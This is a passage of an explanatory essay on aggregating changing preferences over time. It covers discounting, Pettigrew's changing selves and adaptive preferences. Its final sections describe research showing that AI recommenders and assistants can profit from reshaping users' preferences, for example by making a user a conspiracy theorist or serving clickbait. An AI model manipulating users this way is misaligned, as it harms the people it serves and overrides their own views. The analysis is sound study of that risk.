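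Restricting the choice to policies without memory doesn't make the problem easier to solve. The paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any such policy reaches a given level of welfare, even for two people with identical rewards. The best policy overall only needs to count steps, and a computer can find it in polynomial time unless some discount factors are extremely close together. In the long run the most patient person's gains outweigh everyone else's, so the algorithm first finds the best policy for that person, using the others' interests to break ties. It then calculates how long departures from that policy might still increase welfare, and solves for those early steps by working backwards from the last one.

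In the hotel example, the departure lasts two years. It can last much longer when people are almost equally patient. In another of the paper's examples, the discount factors are about 0.526 and 0.524, and the agent should choose one option until roughly step 762 and the other afterwards, even though the decision is the same.

### Weights that change with the date

The proof of Pitis's theorem on combining different discount factors shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose that each objective and the group's ranking obey the standard rules for choice under uncertainty, that the group is indifferent whenever every objective is, that every objective has some influence, and that today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's ranking. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the group's value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every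 state. Now compare the weights on two objectives before and after one step. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ the individual discount factors and $\gamma$ the group's, consistency requires

$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma.$$

Both hold only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$. So the aggregation works for some combinations of objectives and fails for others, unless the weights can depend on what has already happened.

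Pitis's solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. His example is a person who values both play and work. Playing today is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and working today is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Playing once and then working forever has a value of 3.2, compared with 3.0 for working from the start. But if the person resets the weights to be equal each day, playing today and working from tomorrow always looks best, so they play every day, which is worth only 1 in total.

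With Pitis's weights, play has a weight of 0.5 on the second day and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing that day is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and working $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$, so the person starts work as planned. The rule needs only one extra number per objective, not a full record of the past.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, use the same weights to answer Jackson and Yariv. They distinguish time consistency, Miyagishima's requirement that two plans keep their order once a shared beginning is over, from two properties that people often confuse with it:

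- Time invariance means that the planner ranks future plans in the same way at every date, whatever has happened before.
- Stationarity means that at any one date, putting the same step in front of two plans doesn't change their order.

Any two of the three properties imply the third. A person with a constant discount factor has all three, so we can't tell from her choices which of them she cares about. Constantine and Patience's household lacks stationarity, because its ranking on a given day reverses if both options are delayed by a day. The household goes back on its plan only if it also weights its two members equally again the next day, which is time invariance. Jackson and Yariv's requirement about the extra period combines stationarity with time invariance. If the group gives up time invariance, it can keep its plans without a dictator.

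To do so, person $i$'s weight at date $\tau$ can be proportional to $w_i \beta_i^{\tau}$, where $w_i$ is the weight at the start and $\beta_i$ is the person's discount factor. In the hotel, Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Her weight is twice his after one year and four times his after two:

| Years to wait from that date | Year 0 (1 to 1) | Year 1 (2 to 1) | Year 2 (4 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
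| 0 | 13.00 | 24.00 | **46.00** |
| 1 | 14.00 | **24.33** | 45.00 |
| 2 | **14.11** | 24.00 | 43.78 |
| Never | 13.50 | 22.50 | 40.50 |

The best remaining wait falls from two years to one to none, and the hotel is renovated on schedule, because the agent keeps using the total calculated in year zero. Millner and Heal show that shifting the weights in this way is equivalent to keeping them constant and judging each person's whole stream of utility from the starting date. Miyagishima's criterion also stays consistent by taking the past into account.

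The 2018 paper presents these weights as the only ones that make a weighted sum consistent. A correction by Ma (2023), also titled *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, gives an example showing that they are sufficient but not necessary. The reply to Jackson and Yariv still holds, because it requires only that some weights make the sum consistent.

There is some evidence that real households behave this way. In a 2014 study of household spending, Adams and colleagues strongly rejected the model in which members share a discount factor and have constant weights, and found considerable support for one in which the weights shift with the date. They took this as evidence that households are inconsistent, but Millner and Heal point out that a household with shifting weights can be consistent.

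### What it costs to keep to the plan

The agent sticks to the plan because these weights steadily reduce the influence of impatient people. After ten years it gives Alice 1,024 times as much weight as Bob, although he still owns half the hotel. Even in year two, investing lowers what Bob gets from then on from 4.5 to 2, while Alice gains only 2, so an agent that cared equally about their futures at that point would cancel the work.

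Bob got a two-year delay in return, which, judged from the start, raised his value from 2 to 4.22 and lowered Alice's from 11 to 9.89. If he could count on cancelling the investment later, she would have no reason to accept the delay. This is a good reason to hold him to the plan if he agreed to it, but a weaker one if the agent chose the plan by adding up utilities without asking him.

Millner and Heal's defence relies on an example in which time invariance seems clearly unfair. Ada and Bertha, identical twins with equal wealth, inherit a cousin's fortune at 60, and a planner gives each half. Ada, who is impatient, spends most of hers over the next ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returned after those ten years would see that the twins had equal claims but unequal savings, and would give some of Bertha's money to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to feel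 that Ada should bear the consequences of her past spending.

This is the same argument from responsibility that was made about Al's wealth, and it fits the hotel case no better than it fitted the case of friends sharing dinners. Alice and Bob have had the same income every year, so Bob hasn't used up anything Alice saved.

The argument also assumes that the same people are present throughout. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that finds a large oil deposit. In each generation, some citizens care a lot about their descendants and others care little, and the people alive then decide how much oil to extract. Earlier generations have no vote, so the weights are likely to start afresh each time. Millner and Heal are predicting what such a country would do, not setting a standard for what it should do. An assistant whose users come and go is in a similar position, because new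 users had no part in making the plan it is following.

The choice of starting date matters too. Two identical hotels could have owners with the same wishes and the same patience, but agents that began planning two years apart. With shifting weights, one agent would invest today and the other would wait. For the twins, the day of the inheritance is a natural starting date. A household that has used an assistant for years may have no such date, and the installation date seems a poor reason to favour one member over another.

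Shifting weights also don't adapt to real changes in what people want. Pitis describes the result as a dictatorship of the first period, since the preferences held at the start determine everything that follows. He argues that the current generation "should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". One remedy is to commit to a plan for a limited time and then reset the weights. In his example of work and play, playing for one day and then working for the next 30 is already worth more than working for ever, whatever happens afterwards, but each reset brings another day of play.

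The remedy Pitis prefers, historical discounting, lets the old weights fade. After each step, the planner mixes the weight carried over from the past with the weight that the objective would get if planning started now:

$$\text{new weight} = \eta \times \text{carried-over weight} + (1-\eta) \times \text{fresh weight}.$$

At $\eta = 1$ the first planner decides for ever, and at $\eta = 0$ every planner starts afresh. Pitis tests the rule on someone who gradually loses the taste for daily play over ten steps and comes to value playing once every ten steps instead:

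| $\eta$ | Resulting behaviour | Value to the first planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

With $\eta = 0.9$, the first planner gets 97% of the highest possible value, and the person still ends up living by the new taste. The first planner loses little here because it heavily discounts everything after the first few weeks. It would lose more if it were very patient, or if the new taste took over sooner. The last column also doesn't count what the later planners gain or lose, and they may not agree that 14 steps of work were worth it.

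## Which of a person's successive preferences should count

The early and late planners in Pitis's example disagree about the 14 steps of work because they judge the same steps by different tastes. Which policy is optimal therefore depends on whose judgement is used. Most of the totals so far were calculated by valuing each step according to the preferences people held at that step, which is the fourth condition for step-wise choice to be optimal. This is one of several options, and choosing another can reverse the result.

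### Three ways to score the same decisions

Let $U^0$ be the profile at the start, $U^t$ the profile at step $t$ and $U^T$ the profile at the end. Current-preference scoring judges each decision $a_t$ by the preferences held when it is made, initial-preference scoring by those held at the start, and final-preference scoring by those held at the end:

$$W_{\text{current}} = \sum_t \gamma^t R(U^t, a_t), \qquad W_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t \gamma^t R(U^0, a_t), \qquad W_{\text{final}} = \sum_t \gamma^t R(U^T, a_t).$$

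If the process never ends, $U^T$ is the profile in which people settle.

In the three-user example, where choosing y even once makes all three users like it much more, the scores with a discount factor of 0.9 are:

| | Current | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| x for ever | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| y for ever | 138 | 30 | 150 |

Users value y half as much as x under their initial preferences, but two and a half times as much as x under the preferences y leaves them with. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it does not come from a miscalculation or a bad forecast.

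The method of scoring matters even if the assistant influences no one. Take the earlier case of ten users, seven of whom favour x in the launch week and only four in the nine weeks after that. Counting the requests each policy satisfies over the ten weeks gives:

| | Current | Initial | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x (the fixed policy) | 43 | **70** | 40 |
| x once, then y (the step-wise policy) | **61** | 34 | 58 |
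| Always y | 57 | 30 | **60** |

Each policy scores highest under a different method. The step-wise policy is optimal under current-preference scoring, as the proof for independent drift implies, but ranks second under the other two methods.

Final-preference scoring has odd consequences when taken literally. If a household turns vegetarian in December, the steaks it enjoyed in March count as failures. The results also depend on when the period ends. If the household goes back to eating meat in January, extending the period by a month makes those steaks count as successes again.

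### Desires a person no longer has

Initial-preference scoring gives full weight to wishes that people may have since lost. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether such wishes should count at all. For example, he asked whether a man who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young has any reason to write poems once he has lost that desire.

Most people would say that a man's youthful desire to become a poet doesn't count once he has lost it. Parfit saw that this is awkward for anyone who thinks that all parts of a life matter equally. If a desire doesn't count because it is past, it is hard to see why a future desire should count. Parfit stipulated that the young man wanted to become a poet even if he later stopped caring about it. Unlike many desires, then, this one was not conditional on his continuing to have it.

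Parfit's distinction helps show when scoring by initial preferences is reasonable. Someone who asks for curry in September presumably doesn't want it in December if she has tired of it by then, so the assistant should forget the request. But a person who asks for help to stop smoking wants that help most on the days when she would rather have a cigarette. One objection to honouring even this kind of wish is that people also change their minds for good reasons, and a rule that always favours the earlier preference would disregard those changes too.

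Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a similar example. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but is now set on studying particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Pettigrew argues that past preferences should sometimes count, chiefly when the present self benefits from a sacrifice a past self made. If Blandine had gone without holidays to save for a music career and now wanted to spend the savings on a physics degree, her earlier wish to be a musician would deserve some weight.

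### Judging a life by the person who leads it

Choices that change the chooser are harder. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. She will regret her decision either way. Suppose that she would rate the two lives as follows:

| | Married life | Single life |
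|---|---|---|
| Her ratings if she marries | 4 | 6 |
| Her ratings if she stays single | 9 | 7 |

Bykvist counts only how she would feel about each life while leading it, so on his view she should ignore the 6 and the 9, compare the 4 with the 7, and stay single. Current-preference scoring treats dinners in much the same way, scoring each by the tastes of the people who eat it. In the three-user example, both approaches favour y.

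One objection is that this rule gives no special weight to the preferences a person has when she decides. If some training would make her delighted with a life that now repels her, she should take the training under this rule. Another objection is that the 4 and the 7 come from different outlooks, and a low rating can simply reflect stricter standards. Pettigrew's character Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it. Her disappointment would be real, but it would partly reflect better judgement.

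### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew treats one person's life as a problem of social choice. Her selves at different times are like members of a group, and whichever self is deciding acts for all of them. Each self $s$ has a "local" utility $u_s(o)$ for a whole course of events $o$, and the deciding self should maximise the "global" utility

$$G(o) = \sum_s w_s\, u_s(o),$$

where the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. The sum includes only the selves who exist in that course of events.

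*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) applies this to people who steer others' choices, as an assistant also does. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges (changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open), proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged judge themselves better off afterwards. This is a form of final-preference scoring. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that a government could nudge someone who doesn't want children into adopting, and the nudge would pass this test if she came to love the child so much that she was glad of it.

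An obvious repair is to require her approval both before and after. Pettigrew shows that this isn't enough, using a case in which parenthood makes everything look worse:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy case, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy case, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy case, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy case, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In the unhappy case, she prefers being a parent at both times, but adopting takes her from a life she rates at 120 to one she rates at 12. If her present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood has a global utility of $\tfrac34 \times 128 + \tfrac14 \times 12 = 99$. Her values won't change if she stays child-free, so that option has a higher global utility of 120. In the happy case, parenthood has the higher global utility, 38 to 12. Pettigrew's revised test allows a nudge only if the person's global utilities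 favour it both before and after.

Because a decision is made on behalf of the whole person, every one of that person's successive selves deserves some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. A self whom the decision affects especially strongly may deserve more. Beyond these obligations, people are free to favour selves whose values and memories are close to their present ones.

The same method works for the three users. Give profile A a weight of $w$ and profile B a weight of $1-w$. Choosing x for ever is worth 60 by either profile, and choosing y for ever is worth

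$$30w + 150(1-w) = 150 - 120w,$$

so y wins unless $w$ exceeds 0.75. The weights from the parenthood cases would produce an exact tie. Current-preference scoring corresponds to $w = 0.1$, because the users hold the preferences of profile A only at the first step, which carries a tenth of the total discounted weight. It may look neutral, but it gives their present selves very little say over a permanent change.

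Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that rationality alone barely constrains the weights given to a person's different selves, so the theory gives little practical guidance. In one example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once retired he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, on the ground that Fernando's present self is closer to him than his retired self is. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same reasoning tells her to commit to the portraits. If that seems wrong, it is because the charitable self has better values, whether it is the present self or the future one. Burri notes that Pettigrew's theory can give extra weight to morally better preferences,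 but an assistant that did this would be judging its users' values.

The weights also shift over time, because people tend to give most weight to their present self, and a later self may then reject the earlier one's decision. Pettigrew replies that choosing for later selves is like choosing for other people. The chooser must give them fair weight but doesn't have to use the weights they would have used in her place. This may justify her decision when she makes it, but her later self can still undo it, as happened every year with the hotel.

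The results also depend heavily on how the scales of different selves compare. In the happy case, the would-be parent should adopt even if she gives her present self 96% of the weight, because 128 is so much larger than the other numbers. If new parents merely use bigger numbers for preferences of the same strength, that conclusion has no support. This is the same problem as comparing a unit on Ben's scale with a unit on Ana's, except that the two scales belong to one person at different times.

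### When a series of approved changes is an improvement

Economists face the same difficulty when they judge policies by preferences that the policies themselves alter. von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod is still usable if we know how its length changes.

He calls preferences adaptive if people lean towards whatever they already have. More exactly, if someone who is used to $a$ prefers $b$, she must still prefer $b$ to $a$ once she is used to $b$. A Berliner with adaptive preferences who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also meet this definition, but the marriage case does not, because in each state the person prefers the other.

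Adaptive preferences can still leave two options, $a$ and $b$, impossible to compare directly, because people may prefer whichever one they are used to. This resembles the three-user example, in which x is better by profile A and y by profile B. Von Weizsäcker proposes looking for a path of smaller steps. A household used to mild curry might refuse a very hot one but welcome a slightly hotter one, and after a few months of gradual increases it might love the very hot one and not want to go back. He calls such a path an improvement sequence, because people approve of each step by the preferences they hold when they take it. If an improvement sequence leads from $a$ to $b$ and none leads back, $b$ is in a sense better.

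This would be useless if improvement sequences could go round in circles, as they do in the marriage case (marry, divorce, marry again). von Weizsäcker proves that they cannot if preferences are adaptive and meet some further conditions, such as changing smoothly with the quantities consumed. The idea of the proof is simple if utilities are comparable across tastes and everyone enjoys an option most when used to it. Write $u(b\,|\,a)$ for the utility of $b$ to someone used to $a$. Along an improvement sequence $a, b, c, \dots$

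$$u(a\,|\,a) < u(b\,|\,a) \le u(b\,|\,b) < u(c\,|\,b) \le u(c\,|\,c) < \dots$$

Each approved step raises utility, and getting used to the result never lowers utility, so the sequence can't return to its starting point. A second theorem establishes that, under further conditions, a single fixed function shows which options can be reached from which others by approved steps. This function can be used the way an ordinary utility function is used when preferences are fixed.

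The further conditions matter for an assistant. von Weizsäcker gives an example with three separate options in which preferences are adaptive and people still go round in a circle:

| Used to | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | c |
| b | c | b | a |
| c | a | c | b |

Adaptive preferences alone don't rule out cycles when there is a short list of separate options, as in a social choice MDP. Someone who starts with a can happily move to b, then to c, then back to a. The second theorem also assumes that people's long-run choices don't depend on their starting tastes. This assumption fails in the three-user example, where the users would choose x forever if they started from profile A and y forever if they started from profile B.

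To infer a gain in welfare from steps that people approve, von Weizsäcker also assumes that people who know their tastes will change still prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are. He calls this the Improvement Axiom. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds it plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less plausible for someone developing a taste for alcohol or tobacco. A smoker may welcome each extra cigarette even though, before starting, they would have refused the whole series.

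Vanberg also objects that if the end of an improvement sequence is truly better than its beginning, a planner could force people straight to the end, as a parent forces a child to practise the piano. That fits badly with von Weizsäcker's aim of respecting free choice. The comment points to an alternative that another economist, Viktor Vanberg, has called choice individualism, on which people should decide for themselves and no one needs to know which option is truly better. That would be enough for a single user who can decline a suggestion. But an assistant can't use it to choose one dish for a household that disagrees, and it protects people less when the assistant's earlier suggestions have shaped what they now choose.

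Von Weizsäcker praises firms that launch products most people would have voted against but later come to value, so he does not require their approval in advance. By that standard, an assistant that gave y to three unwilling users would be helping them.

### Large changes and vague preferences

Public policy offers real cases of this kind. In *Endogenous Green Preferences*, Vora and Zappala conclude from surveys in 38 countries that people who experienced stricter environmental policies in early adulthood support such policies more later in life. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) discusses Ljubljana, the Slovenian capital, where plans for a car-free centre drew protests but approval was high after the change. If residents had wrongly feared that shops would close, they learned something from the change, and their later view deserves more trust. But if they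 just favour whatever is in place, their approval is weak evidence of which arrangement is better.

For small choices, a planner can sometimes ask which preference fits a person's other attitudes. Someone who always takes cake in the canteen, but regrets it and is training for a marathon, is probably better off with fruit. The article argues that this method fails for large interventions because they change those other attitudes too. A car-free centre, for example, may change how much people value being outdoors or getting to work quickly.

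Its own proposal is to treat preferences as a range instead of looking for the one true preference. Suppose that an efficient appliance has an even chance of saving its owner €1,500 or costing her €1,000. If she weights losses twice as heavily as gains, it is worth −€250 to her. If she weights them equally, which she might do once the appliance had become the normal choice, it is worth +€250. Any value in between is also consistent with her preferences. The planner may then use other evidence about what is good for people to choose a value within that range, but not outside it.

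In the three-user example, the range for y runs from 30 to 150 while x stays at 60, so the users' preferences don't determine which is better. The limit is also weaker when the planner can create preferences, because an assistant that can get its users to like almost anything can widen the range until it includes whatever it planned to do.

### People who come to like what they are given

Von Weizsäcker thinks adaptation makes welfare economics possible. Many philosophers also use the term "adaptive preferences", but they see such preferences as a reason to distrust people's satisfaction. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took his example from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He was concerned with people who play down what they can't have without noticing, not people who deliberately train themselves to want less.

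Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the point to poverty and to the position of women. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to expect little and to take pleasure in small things, so their lives can seem adequate when judged by whether their desires are satisfied. Sen and Nussbaum therefore proposed judging how people fare by what they are able to do and be, for instance whether they can be well nourished or get an education. The main objection is that somebody has to choose which abilities matter and may dismiss the considered views of the people concerned, who can be content with a modest life without being resigned to it.

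Whether a score rewards resignation depends on what it measures. Suppose that choosing y moves the three users to a profile C, in which y is still worth 1 to each of them but x has fallen in value from 2 to 0.5. Scored by either current or final preferences, choosing y for ever is worth 30 and choosing x for ever is worth 60, so the assistant gains nothing by lowering the value they place on x.

Suppose the assistant sees only rankings and earns 1 for each user who gets her favourite. Always choosing x is worth 30. Always choosing y is worth 27 when judged by current preferences, because it disappoints everyone only once, and 30 when judged by final preferences. The assistant cannot distinguish profiles B and C, because y is the favourite in both, even though the users flourish in one and have merely given up in the other.

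Ratings may be little better than rankings, because people rate their lives against what they have come to expect. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises this problem for governments that judge policies by self-reported happiness, since institutions also shape the aspirations that those reports depend on. An assistant could expose some cases of resignation by offering x again from time to time, but a user who has fully adapted would turn it down.

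### Adding up selves and people

Combining the preferences of a group also requires choosing an order, because each person has several selves. One method combines each person's selves into a single judgement and then combines the people. The other combines the people at each date and then combines the dates, as the welfare sum in a social choice MDP does. With plain sums, the order makes no difference because both methods add the same numbers.

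With votes it can. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose between two three-year meal subscriptions, x and y, and know how their tastes will change:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Favourite in most years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | x | x | y | x |
| Ben | x | y | x | x |
| Cleo | y | y | y | y |
| Majority | x | y | y | |

If each person votes for the subscription they will favour in most years, x wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each year separately, y wins two years out of three. Political scientists call this pattern Ostrogorski's paradox, usually with political issues in place of years. If every person's preference in every year counts equally, y gets five points and x gets four, whether the points are added up by person or by year first.

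Sums can disagree too once people weight their own selves differently, as Pettigrew allows. This table shows how much better y is than x for Ana and Ben, now and later. Ana gives three quarters of the weight to her present self, and Ben gives three quarters to his later one:

| | Now | Later | By the person's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −4 | +5 | −1.75 |
| Ben | +5 | −4 | −1.75 |
| Sum | +1 | +1 | −3.5 |

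If the assistant adds across people first, y comes out ahead at both dates, so y wins whatever weights the assistant then gives to the two dates. Yet Ana and Ben each prefer x, all things considered. Jackson and Yariv found the same conflict when people differ in patience; here, people differ in how they identify with their future selves. The assistant could avoid the conflict by asking each user, before adding anything up, how much her later self should count. Many users would have no answer ready, since, as Pettigrew points out, people often haven't settled that question even when saving for a pension.

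## How looking further ahead can reward changing the users

A planner that scores each step by the preferences people hold at that step can raise its total in two ways. It can give people more of what they want, or it can get them to want things that are easier to provide. In the three-user example, always choosing y scored 138 instead of 60 only because choosing y once made all three users like it five times as much. Such a change is welcome when a household learns to love Thai food, but the planner scores changes that people would have dreaded in the same way.

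*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). The model adds a person's possible "cognitive states" $\theta$ to the usual states $s$ and actions $a$. A cognitive state includes everything that affects how she rates the system's actions, including her beliefs and moods, because methods that learn preferences from feedback cannot separate these cleanly. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The system's actions affect both the outside world and the person, which move to $s'$ and $\theta'$ with probability $P(s',\theta'|s,\theta,a)$. For a group, $\theta$ could stand for the whole preference profile.

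The model does not specify which $\theta$ to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every $\theta$ the person could reach. The three-user example is normatively ambiguous because always choosing x is best under profile A, while always choosing y is best under profile B.

### When making people easier to please pays off

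In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. The first showing scores −100 because Bob still rates it by his original views. Each further showing in a row scores +100 because he now enjoys them. Two steps of influence total zero, and three total 100. With a horizon of three steps or more, the best plan by current-preference scoring is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

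Over ten steps, this plan scores 800 by the preferences Bob holds at each step, −1,000 by the views he started with and 1,000 by the views he ends with. A step-wise policy would not have changed his views, but if he already believed the theories, it would keep supplying them.

Carroll and colleagues then change the story but keep the numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudges now, but once she has more energy she wants them, even for days when she is tired. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the numbers can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical. The numbers probably leave out something relevant, such as how Bob came by his new views. But to include it, a designer would have to get users to express everything relevant as rewards, which Carroll and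 colleagues think is very hard in practice.

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. The model uses an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step. The way a person's preferences develop under this policy is their natural evolution. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths that her preferences might take:

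$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \,|\, \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \,|\, \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. Under independent drift no policy can do so, and the incentive never arises. The definition also covers side effects. If an objective rewarded random behaviour, and random behaviour happened to shift people's tastes, that would count too.

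Carroll and colleagues prove that planning far enough ahead creates an influence incentive under a simple condition. Take a finite problem without randomness and with two possible sets of preferences, A and B. The person starts with A, a particular action switches her to B, and she can never go back. Let $\bar r_A$ be the best long-run average score per step without the switch, and $\bar r_B$ the best average after it, with each step judged by the preferences she holds at the time. If

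$$\bar r_B > \bar r_A,$$

then every optimal policy causes the switch once the horizon $H$ is long enough. The switch has a fixed cost, while the gain from it grows with every later step. In the three-user example the averages are 15 and 6, and without discounting y already wins over two steps by 18 to 12. If the averages differed by only 0.01 and the switch cost 100, it would still pay off after about 10,000 steps. Discounting can prevent this by shrinking the later gains, as it did for the three users when the discount factor was below 1/4.

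A planner may even gain from influence that the person would reject under both sets of preferences:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced preferences | 25 | 20 |

Here the person has the influenced preferences at the next step if the system influences her, and the original ones if it does nothing. In both rows she would rather the system did nothing. But over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, while influencing her nine times and then doing nothing scores 185, because she rates everything 20 points higher after influence. The same kind of shift in scale made no difference when choosing a single dinner.

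The unanimity condition would forbid this influence at every step, so this example supports the condition better than MoveOn's choice of causes does. Someone who thinks the numbers measure happiness could reply that the influenced person is happier, but that again depends on how her old and new scales compare.

Another defence of current-preference scoring is that Bob's −100 must be too small, because if he truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, his loss should be large enough to cancel all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that the later Bob could then raise his own numbers until the gains outweighed the loss again, and the two would go on raising their numbers for ever.

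### Why no length of horizon is safe

A short horizon can also do damage, although Bob's case suggests keeping it short. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a misleading article gets more engagement than proper news today, but readers who fall for it become disillusioned and enjoy later articles less. Suppose, for illustration, that a trusting reader gets 3 from clickbait and 2 from proper news, and a disillusioned reader gets 1 from either. Over ten steps, the step-wise policy serves clickbait immediately and earns 12, while the best plan serves proper news nine times and then clickbait, and earns 21. The optimal plan in the original example also ends with clickbait, because no later trust is at stake at the last step.

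Earlier researchers had given conflicting advice about this. Some recommended short horizons to prevent influence, some showed that a one-step horizon can still lead to it, and some suggested that longer horizons could remove it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon:

- It makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that plans three steps ahead can't discover a way of changing people that takes ten.
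- It gives influence more time to repay its cost, as with Bob.
- It brings long-term damage into the calculation, as with clickbait.

Lengthening the horizon can make influence worthwhile, and lengthening it further can reverse that. In one of the paper's examples, influence earns a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by 1 each step after that, while doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing only for horizons of six to fifteen steps. A real system also has many ways to influence people at once. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a horizon long enough to capture the harm from clickbait might also be long enough for a recommender to learn that addicted users watch more.

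It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. A video site may choose one video at a time, but score each by how long it predicts the user will keep watching during that session. A policy is step-wise only if its score covers nothing beyond the current step, so this one is not step-wise. If the site keeps retraining its predictor on the results of its own choices, it is in effect carrying out policy iteration, a standard method for finding a horizon-optimal policy. Carroll and colleagues show that this process reaches the long-run optimum if the predictions are accurate enough, though real sites also filter their lists and face changing conditions, which may weaken the effect.

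### Eight possible objectives

If changing the horizon can't solve the problem, a designer could change what the system maximises. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | What it maximises | What it gets right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | The total, judging each step by the preferences held then | Each moment counts as the person living it sees it | Often rewards influence |
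| Final preferences | The total, judged by the preferences held at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
| Initial preferences | The total, judged by the preferences held at the start | Changing people's preferences brings no direct reward | Can cause lock-in, or lead people into lives they come to hate |
| Natural shifts | The total, judged by the preferences people would have had without the system | Allows for changes that the system did not cause | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still reward influence |
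| Constrained current preferences | The current-preference total, using only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged | Rules out all influence | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic | The current step alone | Brings no reward for setting up later gains | Allows clickbait and flattery, and may perform poorly |
| Privileged preferences | The total, judged by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Works well if the designer is right | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead people away from that set |
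| ParetoUD | No total; it picks an efficient policy that is at least as good as inaction by every reachable set of preferences | No version of the person would rather the system had done nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The step-wise policy follows the myopic objective. In the last row, a policy is "efficient" if no other permitted policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the others.

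Scoring every step by a user's initial preferences can still reward a system for influencing the user, even though changing the user's preferences doesn't change the scoring standard. Carroll and colleagues test this kind of scoring on a variant of Parfit's poet. Derek wants above all to write poetry but does nothing about it, and an AI assistant could push him to start. Once he is a poet, he will hate the life. By his initial preferences, the assistant should push him and keep him there, although he will then rate every step at −10. The opposite problem arises if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start. The system will then keep him one, and will pull him back if he recovers. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob will repeat that this is what he wants.

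Here is what the objectives lead to in the three cases when Bob starts with his original views. The comparison omits privileged preferences because the answer there depends on the set chosen.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | Influences him | Leaves him alone | Proper news until the last step |
| Final preferences | Influences him | Pushes him until the last step | Proper news |
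| Initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| Constrained current preferences | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Proper news |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Proper news |

Two of the objectives give an acceptable answer in all three cases, but these cases make them look better than they are. Inaction happens to be acceptable in each one because Carroll and colleagues treat proper news as the recommender's default. In Diana's case, the same two objectives mean that the trainer never nudges her.

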